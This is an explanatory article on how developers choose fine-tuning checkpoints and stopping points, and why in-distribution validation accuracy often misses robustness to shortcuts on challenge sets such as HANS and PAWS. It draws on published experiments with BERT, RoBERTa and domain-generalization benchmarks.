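# Choosing Checkpoints and Stopping Points for Robust Language Understanding

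## How a checkpoint is chosen and what held-out accuracy measures

Fine-tuning adapts a general-purpose language model to a particular task. A developer takes a model already trained on a large body of text, adds a small output layer, and continues training on labelled examples of the task. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) after each small batch of examples. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. A training run can produce many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. Developers usually score each checkpoint on examples held out from training and keep the one with the highest score. However, two checkpoints with similar held-out scores can differ widely in accuracy on inputs where a convenient pattern in the training data no longer holds.

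### Checkpoints, seeds and stopping

The number of candidates can get large. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on four classification tasks. The model's 340 million weights started from their pretrained values, except for the 2,048 weights of the new output layer, which started at random. Over 2,100 runs, Dodge and colleagues changed only the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Here the seeds determined the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. On RTE, a task with about 2,500 training examples, accuracy varied across runs with a standard deviation of nearly 7 percentage points, and some runs failed to learn anything useful. On a sentiment task with 67,000 training examples, the standard deviation was about 0.3 points.

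Developers normally split their labelled data into three sets. They train the model on the training set and compare checkpoints on the validation set, often called the development or dev set, which makes it the selection set. They use the test set only for the final score, not for any choices along the way. If all three sets come from the same distribution, accuracy on the validation or test set is in-distribution accuracy.

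A separate test set is needed because the best of many noisy validation scores will, on average, overestimate the chosen checkpoint's true accuracy. RTE has only 277 validation examples, so the score of a checkpoint with 70% true accuracy has a standard error of about 2.8 points from the choice of examples alone. The highest score among 625 runs is therefore partly due to luck. *path_boost* (2026), which describes a software package for a different kind of model, warns that the score on any set used to decide when training stops is similarly optimistic, and that the reported figure has to come from separate data. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies models fine-tuned on mathematics and treats the "best checkpoint" as an estimate that depends on the validation data. Its experiments did not resolve whether choosing that checkpoint is better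 than keeping the last one.

A validation score can also end training. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) distinguish two procedures that often go by the same name. In post-hoc selection, training runs for a fixed number of epochs and the developer then picks the checkpoint with the best validation score, $e^\star = \arg\max_e v(\theta_e)$, where $\theta_e$ is the checkpoint after epoch $e$ and $v$ is the validation criterion. In patience-based early stopping, training stops after a set number of consecutive epochs without a new best score, and the developer keeps the best checkpoint so far.

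Suppose validation accuracy over five epochs would be 83.9, 84.6, 84.4, 84.5 and 84.9. With a patience of two, training stops after epoch 4 and the developer keeps the checkpoint from epoch 2, so the better checkpoint from epoch 5 is never produced. Post-hoc selection would have found it, but would have required the extra epoch of training.

How well a criterion works depends on whether it only ranks checkpoints from a completed run or also decides when to stop training. Apicella and colleagues measured how far each selected checkpoint fell short, on test data, of the best checkpoint in the full run. When the criterion only ranked checkpoints, choosing by the metric of interest, such as accuracy, often did as well as choosing by validation loss, or better. When the criterion also controlled stopping, choosing by the metric sometimes left larger shortfalls, and no criterion was best in every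 case. Their experiments used tabular and image data, so the ranking of criteria may not carry over to language, but a stopping rule also limits which checkpoints are available in language training.

Developers choose hyperparameters in the same way. These are settings, such as learning rate and batch size, that they fix before a run starts. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) list the stopping epoch as another hyperparameter. For each training method on their two language datasets, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, with five runs of each and seven epochs per run, which produced 1,750 end-of-epoch models per method and dataset. They used a single validation criterion to pick both the settings and the epoch, so neither choice took account of anything that criterion didn't measure.

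### The tasks and their shortcuts

Much of the evidence about robust checkpoints comes from two tasks. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Given the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", the expected answer is neutral. In paraphrase identification, a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights to Florida from NYC" are paraphrases, but "Flights from Florida to New York" is not a paraphrase of either.

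The standard inference corpus is MultiNLI (MNLI). Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built it by showing paid workers a sentence and asking them to write three new ones: one definitely true given the original, one possibly true and one definitely false. The training set has 392,702 pairs from five genres of English. Researchers usually measure in-distribution accuracy on the "matched" half of the development set, which covers the same genres and has 9,815 usable pairs, according to *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023).

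Workers who write sentences to order leave patterns behind. When every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label is usually entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs that fit this pattern and 261 that go against it. A link of this kind, which holds in the training data but not in general, is a spurious correlation, and a model that relies on it is using a shortcut. Examples whose labels contradict the correlation are counterexamples. (About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could get them right with a second shortcut and never unlearn the first.)

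McCoy and colleagues wrote the HANS test set to expose models that depend on word overlap. For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge," but the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. Both premises contain every word of the hypothesis, so a model that relies on overlap answers "entailment" both times. It is right about the first premise, where it gives the same answer as a model that worked out who paid whom.

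HANS has 30,000 such pairs, which McCoy and colleagues generated from templates. A third of them target plain word overlap. The rest target two narrower versions of the shortcut, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical phrase within it. Half the pairs fit the shortcut and half contradict it, and each pair is labeled either entailment or non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues trained four models, including BERT, on MNLI. All four scored well on MNLI itself, but most scored below 10% on most of the contradicting pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Because half the pairs fit the shortcut, a model that always follows it scores 50% on HANS overall.

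HANS is a challenge set, a test set built so that a particular shortcut gives wrong answers. Robust accuracy is accuracy on examples where the training data's shortcuts fail, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which test set was used. It can also be used to grade a selection rule by calculating the selection gap, which is the robust accuracy of the best available checkpoint minus that of the checkpoint the rule picked.

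For paraphrases, the corresponding datasets are QQP and PAWS. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) contains real questions from Quora, with about 364,000 training pairs in the version that *GLUE* (2018), a suite of language-understanding tests, made standard. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, noticed that only around 1,000 QQP pairs use exactly the same words, and that 80% of those are paraphrases. In QQP, then, two questions with the same words usually have the same meaning. To create pairs where this pattern doesn't hold, they swapped words within sentences, kept the results that a language model rated as natural, and had human raters correct them and judge the meaning. A typical pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored above 90% on QQP but 33% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Only about 31% of those pairs are paraphrases,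 so BERT did little better than a program that always answers "paraphrase". The development set for these pairs has only 677 pairs.

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) used both pairings in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned for 20 epochs with five seeds and kept the model with the best in-distribution development accuracy, which is the usual rule. But they also found that accuracy on HANS and PAWS keeps rising after in-distribution accuracy levels off.

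CivilComments, the remaining dataset, labels online comments as toxic or not. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) define toxic as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. They released nearly two million labelled comments, 450,000 of which also carry labels for the identities they mention. People attack some groups often enough online that a classifier can learn to treat words like "gay" or "muslim" as signs of toxicity in themselves, a shortcut that does social harm.

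*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying changes between training and test conditions, uses those 450,000 comments. It takes eight identities, splits the comments that mention each into toxic and non-toxic, and scores a model by its lowest accuracy across the resulting 16 groups. A model trained in the ordinary way got 92.2% on average and 56.0% on its worst group. That average is only about 3.5 points above what a program that never flags anything would score, since 88.7% of the training comments are non-toxic.

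### In-distribution accuracy as a weighted sum

In this literature, a group is all the examples that share a label and an attribute. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) grouped MultiNLI examples by label and by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Workers asked to write a false sentence often use these words. For example, given a transcribed remark about something that somebody had noticed and found really funny, one worker wrote "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all."

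The standard development set has few examples of the rarer combinations, and the labels of the official test set are private. Sagawa and colleagues therefore pooled the training and development data and reshuffled them into 50% training, 20% validation and 30% test. Idrissi and colleagues give the resulting training counts, from which the shares follow:

| Label | No negation word | Negation word |
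|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 (27.9%) | 11,158 (5.4%) |
| Entailment | 67,376 (32.7%) | 1,521 (0.7%) |
| Neutral | 66,630 (32.3%) | 1,992 (1.0%) |

Contradictions make up 76% of pairs with a negation word and 30% of the others. A model that predicts "contradiction" whenever a pair contains "never" will usually be right, and its errors will be concentrated in the two small groups at the lower right.

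Every example belongs to exactly one of the six groups. The number of correct answers is then the sum of the correct answers in each group, and dividing by the total gives

$$A(c) = \sum_g p_g \, A_g(c)$$

where $A(c)$ is the in-distribution accuracy of checkpoint $c$, $A_g(c)$ is its accuracy on group $g$, and $p_g$ is the share of examples that belong to group $g$. Worst-group accuracy is the smallest of the $A_g(c)$, whatever its share. The formula needs groups that don't overlap and leave nothing out. The 16 CivilComments groups fail on both counts, since a comment can mention two identities or none. A coarser division that Idrissi and colleagues also list, any identity or none crossed with toxic or not, does satisfy it.

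Suppose two checkpoints differ only on entailments with a negation word. The first gets 40% of them right and the second 70%, a gap that could separate a model that relies on the negation shortcut from one that has largely stopped doing so. These entailments make up only 1,521 of 206,175 examples, so average accuracy rises by 0.0074 × 30, or about 0.22 points. The same 30-point improvement on contradictions without a negation word would raise it by more than 8 points.

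A 0.22-point difference in accuracy is too small to detect reliably on a validation set of 10,000 examples. An accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, which is about 0.36 points here if accuracy is 85%. The better checkpoint answers 22 more examples correctly, but the random choice of validation examples typically shifts the total by about 36 in either direction.

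Sagawa and colleagues' own validation set has roughly 82,000 examples rather than 10,000, which lowers the standard error to about 0.12 points, so a gain of 0.22 points is suggestive but not conclusive. Also, 0.36 points is the standard error of one checkpoint's accuracy. When two checkpoints are scored on the same examples, they share much of the sampling error, and the standard error of the difference depends on how many examples exactly one of them gets right. If those were only the 22 examples that make up the gain in the set of 10,000, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.05 points and the gain would be clear. But checkpoints from different epochs usually each get some examples right that the other gets wrong. If exactly one checkpoint is right on 5% of the examples, the standard error of the difference is 0.22 points, as large as the gain.

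More validation data doesn't fix the other problem, which is how average accuracy weights the examples. A checkpoint that gains 30 points on negated entailments but loses a quarter of a point on everything else has a slightly lower average, so the usual rule discards it even if accuracy is measured perfectly. The validation set already contains the examples needed to tell the two checkpoints apart, since about 74 of the 10,000 would be entailments with a negation word. Accuracy on those 74 has a standard error of just under 6 points, which is coarse but precise enough to detect a 30-point gain.

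## What in-distribution accuracy misses during fine-tuning

Real training runs also produce checkpoints with nearly equal averages and unequal robustness, like the hypothetical pair that differed by 30 points on a rare group. Tu and colleagues found this by scoring a model after every epoch on both ordinary development data and a challenge set. The two curves diverged enough that the researchers called for new ways of choosing checkpoints.

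### Twenty epochs of training

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, with 110 and 340 million weights, and two sizes of RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. For comparison, they also trained the smaller BERT from random weights. They trained each model for 20 epochs on MNLI or QQP, with five seeds.

With the smaller BERT, accuracy on the MNLI and QQP development sets levelled off around epoch 3, but accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about epoch 10. Three or four epochs are normally enough for in-distribution accuracy, so stopping then would have ended training while robust accuracy was still improving.

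These are the average accuracies, in percent, of the checkpoints that Tu and colleagues kept:

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

BERT-base scored 53.8% on HANS in McCoy and colleagues' original experiments. It later reached 62.5%, an increase that Tu and colleagues attributed to longer training. They concluded that in-distribution accuracy is not enough to choose a model or decide when to stop training, and that "we need new model selection criteria for robustness".

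However, they had no such criterion and chose every checkpoint in the table by the usual rule, so 62.5% may not be the best HANS score in those runs. They did not report the selection gap.

When the accuracy curve is flat, choosing the highest-scoring epoch is more or less random. If true accuracy stays constant from epoch 3 onwards and only noise separates the scores, each of the 18 epochs from 3 to 20 is equally likely to be picked. The chosen epoch then comes before epoch 10 about 39% of the time. Patience-based stopping does much worse. Under the same assumption, with a patience of two, fewer than one run in twenty would reach epoch 10.

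### Why counterexamples take longer to learn

Tu and colleagues traced the late gains to a small number of training examples. In MNLI, 727 pairs (0.19% of the training data) have a hypothesis whose words all occur in the premise, but a label other than entailment. In QQP, 247 pairs of questions (0.07%) use the same words but mean different things. With batches of 32 examples, one of these MNLI pairs appears about once every 17 batches. The MNLI count is higher than the 261 reported in the original HANS paper, and Tu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

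Because of how training works, a model will probably learn the shortcut first. The loss for a single example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The example pushes that label's score up with a strength of $1-p$, so an example that the model already gets right with high confidence has almost no effect.

A simplified case has two labels and 100 shortcut-fitting pairs for every counterexample. At the start, $p$ is about 0.5 for every pair. The fitting pairs push with a combined strength of 50 and the counterexample with 0.5, so the model learns the shortcut. Later, the model might assign a probability of 0.995 to the correct label for each fitting pair but only 0.05 for the counterexample. The counterexample then pushes with a strength of 0.95, more than the fitting pairs' combined 0.5.

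*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) argues that early in training, examples that a shortcut can solve often dominate the learning signal and reduce training loss efficiently. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found the same order in a much simpler task, where image classifiers learned to recognise handwritten digits whose colour was a shortcut to the label. The classifiers picked up the colour quickly, and the shape of the digit became dominant only later.

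To see whether BERT followed this pattern on MNLI, Tu and colleagues tracked non-entailment pairs in which at least 80% of the hypothesis words also occur in the premise. Training loss on these pairs fell more slowly than the average loss and took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Development accuracy on these pairs levelled off around epoch 10, compared with around epoch 5 for average accuracy.

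A low training loss could mean that the model had memorised the counterexamples. But accuracy also rose on the development pairs, which the model was not trained on, so BERT must have learned something that carries over to new counterexamples. Tu and colleagues left open why it doesn't just memorise the training counterexamples.

They also tested whether the counterexamples cause the robustness. They retrained the models after removing increasing numbers of MNLI's non-entailment pairs, starting with those with the highest word overlap. Removing the same number of random examples as a control left HANS accuracy unchanged. Once the high-overlap removals reached 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. But 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with complete overlap. The result therefore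 shows that high-overlap non-entailments collectively affect robustness, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the 727.

A second removal experiment, on paraphrases, was more precise. Training BERT-base on QQP and several inference datasets together raised its PAWS accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 QQP pairs with complete overlap and different meanings, PAWS accuracy dropped to 38.2%. Removing 228 random QQP pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Fewer than one in a thousand QQP examples therefore accounted for most of the gain, while QQP accuracy stayed at 91.3%.

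### Stopping on loss

Many developers monitor validation loss instead of accuracy. In Tu and colleagues' runs, this would have ended training even earlier, because the average validation loss rose while accuracy stayed almost the same. Loss can rise without a change in accuracy because it depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss on that example rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the answer still counts as correct because the correct label is still the most probable one.

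Tu and colleagues suggested falling confidence of this kind as one possible explanation. Growing confidence in wrong answers would have the same effect. If the correct label's probability drops from 0.1 to 0.001, the loss triples, but accuracy doesn't change because the answer was already wrong. Under either explanation, selecting by lowest loss favours early checkpoints, while selecting by highest accuracy could still pick a late one.

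Research on shortcuts still follows this practice. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned each model for six epochs and kept the epoch with the lowest validation loss. Its method tries to remove the shortcut at test time, so it may not need a robust starting checkpoint. Still, counterexamples to the shortcut have little effect on the validation loss used to choose that checkpoint.

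### Variation between seeds

Robustness also varies widely among runs of the same length. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times for three epochs each, changing only the random seeds. All the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI development set. On the HANS pairs that contradict the plain word-overlap shortcut, they scored between 5% and 55%, with a mean of 28%.

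Accuracy varied even more on some sentence types. It ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs that swap subject and object, where the model has to recognise that "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor." The highest score on passive sentences was 4%. Accuracy on the two narrower shortcuts was low and varied less between runs, with means of 5% for unbroken stretches of the premise and 13% for complete phrases.

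MNLI does little to distinguish these models. All 100 runs got the same 6,526 of its 9,815 development pairs right and the same 526 wrong. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93% of the pairs. The differences in MNLI accuracy come from the remaining 28% of pairs, and few of those test whether a model can tell subject from object.

Picking the seed with the best validation score may not produce a better model even on in-distribution data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning BERT-base 1,000 times on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset. The 15% of seeds with the best validation scores beat the average by only 0.09 percentage points on the test set. Validation scores predicted test scores better for BERT-large, whose runs varied much more. A validation set can detect a badly failed run, but ordinary differences between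 sound runs are mostly noise, so a small difference in validation accuracy is a weak reason to prefer one seed.

### Whether to train longer

If counterexamples are slow to learn, the obvious remedy is to ignore the plateau and keep training. Tu and colleagues' comparison with earlier work seems to support this, since 20 epochs gave 62.5% on HANS and the earlier figure was 53.8%. But other three-epoch results for BERT-base vary too much for that comparison to show anything by itself:

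- The 100 runs by McCoy and colleagues average about 57%, going by their means for the six categories of HANS.
- Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, adopted the settings of those 100 runs and got 52% over ten seeds, with models that answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS.
- Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, got 62.9%, slightly more than Tu and colleagues got with 20 epochs.

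The three-epoch results differ by 11 points, so something other than the number of epochs must account for the difference, perhaps the software or the learning-rate schedule. The curve within each of Tu and colleagues' runs is better evidence for longer training, because the software and settings stay the same from one epoch to the next.

The gains on HANS were also uneven, which is consistent with the counterexample explanation. The 100 three-epoch runs average about 62% on plain word overlap, 56% on complete phrases and 52% on unbroken stretches. After 20 epochs, BERT-base scored 75.8%, 59.1% and 52.7%. Most of the difference is on plain word overlap, the type that makes up 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI. However, the two sets of results come from different research groups using different code, and plain word overlap may be the easiest part to learn.

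Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues came closer to separating the length of training from its content. They fine-tuned BERT for three epochs on all of MNLI, then for three more, at a lower learning rate, on 63,390 "forgettable" examples, which a much simpler model had either never learned or had learned and later got wrong. Counterexamples are more common among these than in MNLI as a whole. HANS accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.5%. The same amount of extra training on random examples gave 63.6%.

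The choice of training examples therefore mattered much more than the extra training itself. Three passes over 63,390 examples amount to only about half an epoch of MNLI, so this result doesn't settle what long runs do. It does suggest that extra epochs help mainly by repeating the counterexamples, and that a developer who can find them gets the benefit sooner.

Image classifiers behave similarly. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) reports a test on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually gives away the type of bird. Average test accuracy stopped rising after 30 epochs, while accuracy on the counterexamples rose until epoch 50. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) examines classifiers that had learned to respond to a small patch added to the image. Adding the patch changed 33.5% of predictions at first, and about 10% after five more epochs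 that included relevant counterexamples. Because the researchers supplied those counterexamples, the experiment shows that further training can correct a shortcut, but not that ordinary training data will.

#### Too few counterexamples, or too difficult

Longer fine-tuning brings no clear gain on PAWS, where the training data provide too little useful information. After 20 epochs, BERT-base scored 36.1%, compared with 33.5% in the original PAWS experiments and the 34.5% that Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues measured after three epochs. With 677 test pairs, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so gains of this size could be chance. BERT-base without pretraining scored higher, at 40.6%, despite being nearly 8 points worse on QQP. A gain of a few points on PAWS is therefore weak evidence that a model understands word order better.

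QQP has fewer counterexamples than MNLI, and they are also harder to learn from. Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set. On HANS, which comes from a handful of templates, every model soon reached 100%. On PAWS, accuracy climbed slowly and the models struggled to reach 90% even with all the examples. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar. Extra epochs on QQP repeat the same 247 counterexamples, so they cannot provide the variety this task seems to require.

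Fine-tuning on very small training sets can make a model less robust than it was before. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) turned each inference pair into a sentence with a missing word for RoBERTa-large to fill in. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 51.1% on MNLI and 62.6% on HANS. After fine-tuning on 512 examples per label, it scored 84.3% on MNLI but only 54.8% on HANS. Median accuracy fell below 10% on the pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong label.

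Utama and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the number of epochs, and they attributed the damage to the number of training examples rather than the number of training steps. Their 1,536 examples would include about three HANS-like counterexamples if these were as common as in MNLI as a whole. RoBERTa-large with a standard output layer scored 52.6% on HANS after training on the same 1,536 examples. When Tu and colleagues trained the same model on all of MNLI, it scored 77.1%. Utama and colleagues recovered part of the loss by penalising weights for moving away from their pretrained values, which raised HANS accuracy to 60.2% but lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.6 points.

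These findings look like the reverse of Tu and colleagues' curves, but both patterns can occur in the same run. Fine-tuning may first overwrite some of what the model learned in pretraining, because the shortcut is enough for most examples, and then restore part of it as the counterexamples take effect. If there are almost no counterexamples, only the first step happens. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes a similar dip during pretraining. Across saved checkpoints of OLMo2, a language model, accuracy on prompts with a negation fell sharply early on, then rose and levelled off at only around 50%.

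#### Larger models and the last checkpoint

Keeping the final checkpoint of a long run, without a selection rule, may not produce a robust model. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach et al., 2023) tested this with OPT language models of 125 million to 30 billion parameters. It fine-tuned them on 16 examples for 40 epochs and measured robust accuracy on the lexical-overlap subset of HANS. The last checkpoint was sometimes strong on HANS after training on RTE, but typically poor after training on MNLI.

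They also compared the best checkpoint by in-distribution accuracy with the best by HANS accuracy. The second method, oracle selection, uses labels from the target distribution, so it gives an upper reference rather than a realistic method. With in-distribution selection, only the largest models did well on HANS. Oracle selection showed that training smaller models also produced robust checkpoints, but in-distribution selection missed them. For the model with 2.7 billion weights, 7 of 10 runs on RTE had a checkpoint at least as accurate on HANS as on RTE.

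Mosbach and colleagues' results also limit Tu and colleagues' conclusion that pretrained models don't extrapolate to patterns missing from the fine-tuning data. Sixteen examples will rarely include even one HANS-like counterexample, yet the largest models often did as well on HANS as on the data they trained on. Those models seem to have learned during pretraining much of what BERT had to learn from counterexamples, so the case for fine-tuning them for a long time is weaker.

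#### Runs that may be stuck

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence against waiting. The study measured the loss of models whose weights were weighted averages of two fine-tuned models' weights: $\theta_\alpha = \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the loss rises between the two models, a barrier separates them. By this measure, the 100 MNLI models from *BERTs of a feather* fell into two clusters. The 12 models in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% accuracy on sentence pairs whose correct label contradicts plain word overlap, while the others averaged 30.1%. On MNLI itself, the averages were 83.9% and 84.4%.

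Juneja and colleagues asked whether models in the less robust cluster only needed more time. They followed 100 BERT models during fine-tuning on QQP and found that only models near the boundary moved towards the more robust cluster, while models near the middle of either cluster moved further in. They concluded that a run can get trapped in one way of solving the task, and that it may be possible to recognise a bad run early.

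However, these QQP runs lasted only three epochs, which is about when Tu and colleagues' in-distribution curves levelled off and well before their robust accuracy peaked. The two QQP clusters barely differed on PAWS, with average F1 scores (which balance missed paraphrases against false ones) of 0.436 and 0.424. The clusters may also be specific to BERT, since RoBERTa models showed no clear ones. The result doesn't show that a trapped run would still be trapped at epoch 10, but it is a good reason to try several seeds instead of putting all the computing time into one long run.

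#### Newer models

Training longer is worth trying when the data contain enough counterexamples that the model can learn from and when training treats all examples alike. Methods that give rare groups extra weight can become unstable in long runs. It is uncertain how far this applies to newer models. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods under spurious correlations of different strengths. Supervised fine-tuning held up better on complex tasks that depend on long contexts, while two methods that learn from preferences between answers could be more robust in mathematics. No method was best throughout, so a stopping point that suits one method and task may not suit another.

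A longer run also gives the developer more checkpoints to choose from, and the usual selection sets contain very few of the examples that would distinguish them. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on MNLI, with 750 MNLI pairs set aside as a development set, and tested it on HANS. At the rate Tu and colleagues found in the training data, 750 pairs would include one or two HANS-like counterexamples. The full matched development set of 9,815 pairs would include about 18, and accuracy on 18 examples has a standard error of about 12 percentage points if the model gets half of them right.

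## When in-distribution accuracy or model agreement does predict robustness

In-distribution accuracy often predicts robustness better than it does for MNLI and HANS. Researchers have found that on many other pairs of test sets, one from the training distribution and one from elsewhere, the model that does better on the first also does better on the second. When this holds, choosing the checkpoint with the highest in-distribution accuracy also gives the most robust one, and a special selection set is unnecessary.

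### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence comes from image classification. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on in-distribution and shifted test sets. A shifted set might contain newly collected photographs of the same kinds of object, or satellite images from later years. For many of these shifts, the two accuracies fall close to a straight line after a probit transform:

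$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shift}}(f)) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}}(f)) + b$$

Here $A_{\text{ID}}(f)$ and $A_{\text{shift}}(f)$ are model $f$'s accuracies on the two sets, and $a$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the line. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. A straight line can continue indefinitely on this probit scale, but not in raw accuracies, which can't exceed 100%.

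The fit can be very tight. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in probit accuracy on a newly collected test set, and for satellite images it explained 98.4%. Logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line as deep networks on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues scored networks after every epoch and found that training longer moved them along the line.

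If every checkpoint lies exactly on a line with a positive slope, the one with the best in-distribution accuracy also has the best shifted accuracy, so the selection gap is zero, even if the shift greatly lowers every model's accuracy. With $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, for example, a model with 84% in-distribution accuracy gets 69% on the shifted set, and one with 90% gets 78%.

However, a tight fit over a wide range of accuracies is little help in comparing models that are nearly tied. Suppose shifted accuracies are centred on 80%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 on the probit scale, so that most fall between about 60% and 93%. If the line explains 99% of the variation, the typical scatter around it is 0.06, or about 1.7 percentage points at 80% accuracy. That is small enough to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one, but not two checkpoints whose in-distribution accuracies differ by 0.3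 points.

The MNLI and HANS results fit this description. Tu and colleagues' four pretrained models rank in the same order on both datasets, and a straight line on the probit scale explains about 92% of the variation in HANS accuracy (though four points are easy to fit). But McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs of BERT-base span only 0.05 on the probit scale for MNLI, compared with about 1.8 for the HANS pairs where plain word overlap suggests the wrong label. A line from the lowest scores to the highest would have a slope of about 35. MNLI accuracy is therefore a good reason to prefer RoBERTa-large to BERT-base, but it is a poor guide for choosing among BERT-base runs.

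### Selection rules for unseen domains

Research on domain generalization deals with the same selection problem. It trains models on data from several domains, such as different hospitals or styles of drawing, and tests them on a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, noticed that some papers in this field didn't say how they chose their hyperparameters, which left open the possibility that they had used the test data. They argued that a training method is incomplete without a selection rule, and built a testbed, DomainBed, with three rules:

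- Training-domain validation holds back part of each training domain, pools these parts and keeps the model with the best accuracy on the pool. This is the usual rule, and it assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains on all the training domains except one and scores the model on the one left out. It repeats this for each domain, picks the hyperparameters with the best average and retrains on all of them. It assumes that the new domain and the training domains are draws from a common distribution of domains.
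- Oracle selection uses labelled data from the test domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine training methods on seven image datasets. The table gives average test accuracy, in percent, for ordinary training and for invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method meant to learn features that have the same relation to the label in every domain.

| Selection rule | Ordinary training, all seven datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
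|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

For ordinary training, the oracle beats the usual rule by only 1.9 points on average. No other method beat ordinary training by more than one point when both used the same rule. Leave-one-domain-out looks much worse than the usual rule, mostly because of Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, leave-one-domain-out averages 68.7% and the usual rule averages 69.5%.

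Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label, but not in the same way in every domain. It is the only one of the seven datasets built around this kind of shortcut, and the choice of selection rule matters most there. IRM seems to achieve nothing under the usual rule, training-domain validation, but it beats ordinary training by almost 12 points under oracle selection. The search had produced better IRM models that the usual rule did not select.

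These figures don't measure the selection gap between checkpoints of one run. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited the oracle's access to the test domain to 20 queries per method, using only the final checkpoint of each run. The oracle's scores may also be too high. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that choosing a model on a single test domain makes it easy to overfit that domain, and recommends using several.

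According to *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activity from sensor data, most studies in that field still select models by training-domain validation.

The leave-one-domain-out rule can only penalise a shortcut that fails in at least one of the training domains. MNLI has five training genres, but workers wrote the hypotheses for all of them under similar instructions, so the negation and word-overlap shortcuts probably work in whichever genre is left out.

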